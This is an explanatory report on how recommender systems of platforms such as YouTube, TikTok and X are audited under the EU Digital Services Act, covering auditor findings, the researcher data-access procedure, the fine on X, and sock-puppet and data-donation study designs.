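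| Question | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do users' settings change the recommendations? | EY compared the output before and after a change | EY checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | KPMG couldn't confirm this for the whole period |
| Can the platform tell who is a minor? | EY reported "reasonable accuracy" without a method or figures | EY relied on the age users state | KPMG gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because the Commission was investigating |
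| Does the platform prevent ads based on sensitive data? | EY checked that advertisers couldn't select such data | EY pointed to contracts that make others responsible for the data | KPMG tested whether TikTok blocked ads containing forbidden keywords |

Most of these checks cover rules and settings rather than what users receive. Even if a keyword filter works perfectly, the advertising system can still find people with a particular illness through the videos they watch. This is another example of the proxy problem, which can't be detected by reading the list of banned words.

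EY's test of YouTube's settings may be weak evidence, even though the Knight-Georgetown Institute considers it the most robust of its kind. Recommendations also change when nobody touches the settings. The quoted description of the test doesn't mention repeating the comparison with the settings unchanged, which would have shown how much recommendations vary on their own.

Solarova and colleagues point out that the firm that admitted it couldn't test something reached negative conclusions, while claims without supporting evidence received positive ones. If this pattern is general, it rewards auditors for being vague. But only two firms wrote these reports, and KPMG wrote just one, so the pattern may reflect the firms' habits or real differences between the platforms. The researchers also saw only the public versions, which may describe the tests in less detail than the confidential ones.

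The audits also used different definitions, which makes the results hard to compare. Pinterest defined main parameters as the "most significant" criteria and Snap as the "primary factors", while the audits of YouTube and X gave no definition. In the Facebook audit, EY wrote that the company itself had to supply definitions or benchmarks for many of the obligations, which can make those obligations easier to meet. X's auditor cut back its planned tests because the experts it needed were unavailable.

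Solarova and colleagues propose adding simulated users to these audits. The firms used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting documents, interviewing managers and watching staff carry out a procedure. These methods work well for an accounting system, which stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender keeps learning from new data. Simulated users could test it repeatedly during the year. The argument is sound, though the researchers' institute, KInIT, has an interest in the proposal because it builds software for audits of this kind.

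Audit firms would also be better placed than outsiders to run sock puppets, because they could ask the platform what it had recorded about each account and check the answer in its databases. But the platform pays the firm. The law forbids fees that depend on the result and limits a firm to ten consecutive years with the same company, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be less thorough.

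Companies have since published more reports, including a round in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of them. The library should make it easier to check whether the testing has improved.

### How researchers get data

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a page from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two ways for researchers to request data. For public data, such as posts that anyone can read, they apply directly to the platform. This data can show what was available to recommend, but not which inputs a recommender uses. In the TikTok audit of polarising topics, for example, a count of newly posted climate videos would have helped to test the suspicion of suppression.

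To get data that isn't public, researchers need approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that each EU country appoints under the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of data researchers may request, much of which black-box auditors lack. The examples include the content individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, A/B test results, and changelogs, which record changes to a system.

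The procedure has up to four stages:

1. The researchers apply. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also show that they need the data to study a risk to society in the EU.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request.
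3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has 15 days to decide.
4. If the platform still disagrees, it can ask for mediation, which can take another 65 working days. The coordinator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides can't agree.

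All four stages could take about 33 weeks, or nearly eight months, and the coordinator can extend the second. The system may have changed by then. For example, X published a rewritten recommender in January 2026, four months after updating the code for the previous one.

By mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data, so this route had produced no research results. The source is *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which summarizes a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller said that regulators examine applications very closely and send researchers several rounds of questions before they even consider approval. A study of several platforms needs a separate application for each one. Applications for public data have sometimes run into problems too, because platforms disagree about what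 counts as public and some respond slowly.

Researchers also have to describe the data they want and justify needing it before they know what the platform holds, so someone who doesn't suspect that a bot score exists won't ask for it. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to help with this, but Weller called the existing ones highly superficial. The regulation doesn't require the catalogues to be complete, although it lets researchers request unlisted data.

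Another dispute is about the word "data", which neither the Act nor the regulation defines. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by interpreting "data" to mean predefined, anonymised and aggregated datasets. An aggregate might show how many accounts a typical user follows, but not the information the recommender had about a particular account when it selected a post.

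### The fine on X

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* lists three breaches. X's paid checkmark misled users, its advertising archive was unreliable and not transparent enough, and it obstructed researchers by banning scraping and putting unnecessary hurdles in its application process.

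Besides dropping the ban for eligible researchers, X has promised to speed up that process and provide public data for free. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that an advisory board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X intended to have the changes audited. The Commission still accepted it after clarifying several points. X must submit an independent audit of the changes after its deadline in mid-January 2027.

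The decision may make it easier to study what people post on X, but it doesn't require X to reveal anything about how it ranks those posts. An auditor who wants to know whether X registered a sock puppet's gender would still have to use the slower process for requesting non-public data or check the account's own settings.

### Combining access with sock puppets

Weller argued that researchers need to combine data obtained under the Act with scraping, data donation and other methods. Under the Commission's regulation, platforms are not to restrict researchers' analytical tools, partly so that researchers can combine data from different sources. No researcher had received non-public data by September 2026, so the designs below are possibilities.

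Researchers could use a platform's usage data to decide how to configure their sock puppets. Suppose raising the declared age increases the share of political posts by 1 percentage point for light users, 4 points for moderate users and 12 points for heavy users. An auditor who runs equal numbers of each type finds an average effect of (1 + 4 + 12) / 3, or about 5.7 points. If 70% of real users are light, 25% moderate and 5% heavy, according to the platform's data, the average effect across real users is 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 12 = 2.3 points.

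The auditor could apply these weights after the experiment, so even late data would be useful. But the correction works only for traits that appear in the data. If heavy users also have older accounts, and account age affects the feed, results from new sock puppets will still be wrong for heavy users.

A second design is to ask the platform what it recorded about the sock puppets. The TikTok researchers who discovered the missing likes did this by using their right to a copy of their accounts' data. A request under Article 40(4) might also cover what the platform had inferred about each account and which A/B tests the account was in.

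Auditors could remove a source of noise if they knew which accounts were in which A/B tests. Suppose an auditor runs ten "male" and ten "female" accounts, and gender has no effect. The platform is testing a change that raises the share of political posts from 20% to 40%, and by chance it has put seven of the male accounts and three of the female ones in the test. The male accounts then average 34% political posts and the female ones 26%. The auditor could tell from the duplicate accounts that the results were noisy, but with the platform's records could also compare accounts in the same test group and find no difference.

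The auditor should finish the experiment before naming the accounts, so that the platform can't give them special treatment. Even applying for data might reveal the audit, since the coordinator publishes the topic of each request it sends. But if the auditor waits until the experiment ends to apply and the procedure takes eight months, the platform may have deleted the records. Auditors could limit this risk by asking for the accounts' own data immediately under privacy law and using Article 40(4) for the rest. It is also uncertain whether a coordinator would approve a request about fake accounts that break the platform's terms.

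### Privacy, trade secrets and manipulation

A record of everything someone saw on TikTok could reveal an illness or their political views, even without a name attached. The coordinator can therefore require researchers to analyse such data in a secure system without downloading it. While the rules were being drafted, platforms argued that researchers couldn't be trusted with sensitive data. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell the data, which is a fair criticism but doesn't make the data less sensitive.

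The combined designs reduce the problem because they need fewer personal records. Researchers can use totals to decide how many light and heavy users to simulate, and a sock puppet has no personal data of its own, although its feed contains other people's posts. Researchers would still need real users' records to find out how many people see harmful content.

The law protects trade secrets, but a platform can't refuse a researcher's data request just by citing them. The European Commission says commercial considerations should normally affect how researchers get access, for example by adding security requirements, rather than whether they get it. Companies have more freedom to remove confidential information from the public versions of their audit reports. TikTok blacked out the definition of "easily accessible" in its report, though a competitor seems unlikely to gain anything from knowing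 it.

Confidential access also weakens the objection that disclosure helps spammers, because spammers don't see the data. Some risk remains, since researchers must commit to making their results public. But a study of how a platform detects bots could report that suspected bots receive different posts, without revealing which signals the platform uses to flag them.

### Depending on data the platform selects

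The most serious weakness of researcher access is its reliance on the platform to supply the data used to scrutinise it. The platform might omit data by mistake, or fail to mention a fact that changes what the data means. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) gives the example of a collaboration between a platform and academics around the 2020 US election, in which the platform's temporary changes to its algorithm were not disclosed. Researchers who don't know about such a change may mistake the results for the platform's normal behaviour.

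Researchers can expose some of these problems by asking volunteers to record their own feeds, then checking whether each recorded post appears in the data the platform provides for the same people. If the platform had left out 1% of posts at random, a sample of 300 recorded posts would have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of including at least one missing post. The platform shouldn't know in advance who the volunteers are, or it could provide complete data only for them.

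Sock puppets could help detect temporary changes to the algorithm. Auditors could start a few new, identically configured accounts every day throughout a study and record the first hundred posts each one is shown. If the feeds suddenly changed, the cause might be the algorithm or the day's news, but the auditors would have a specific date to ask about and could request the changelog for that week.
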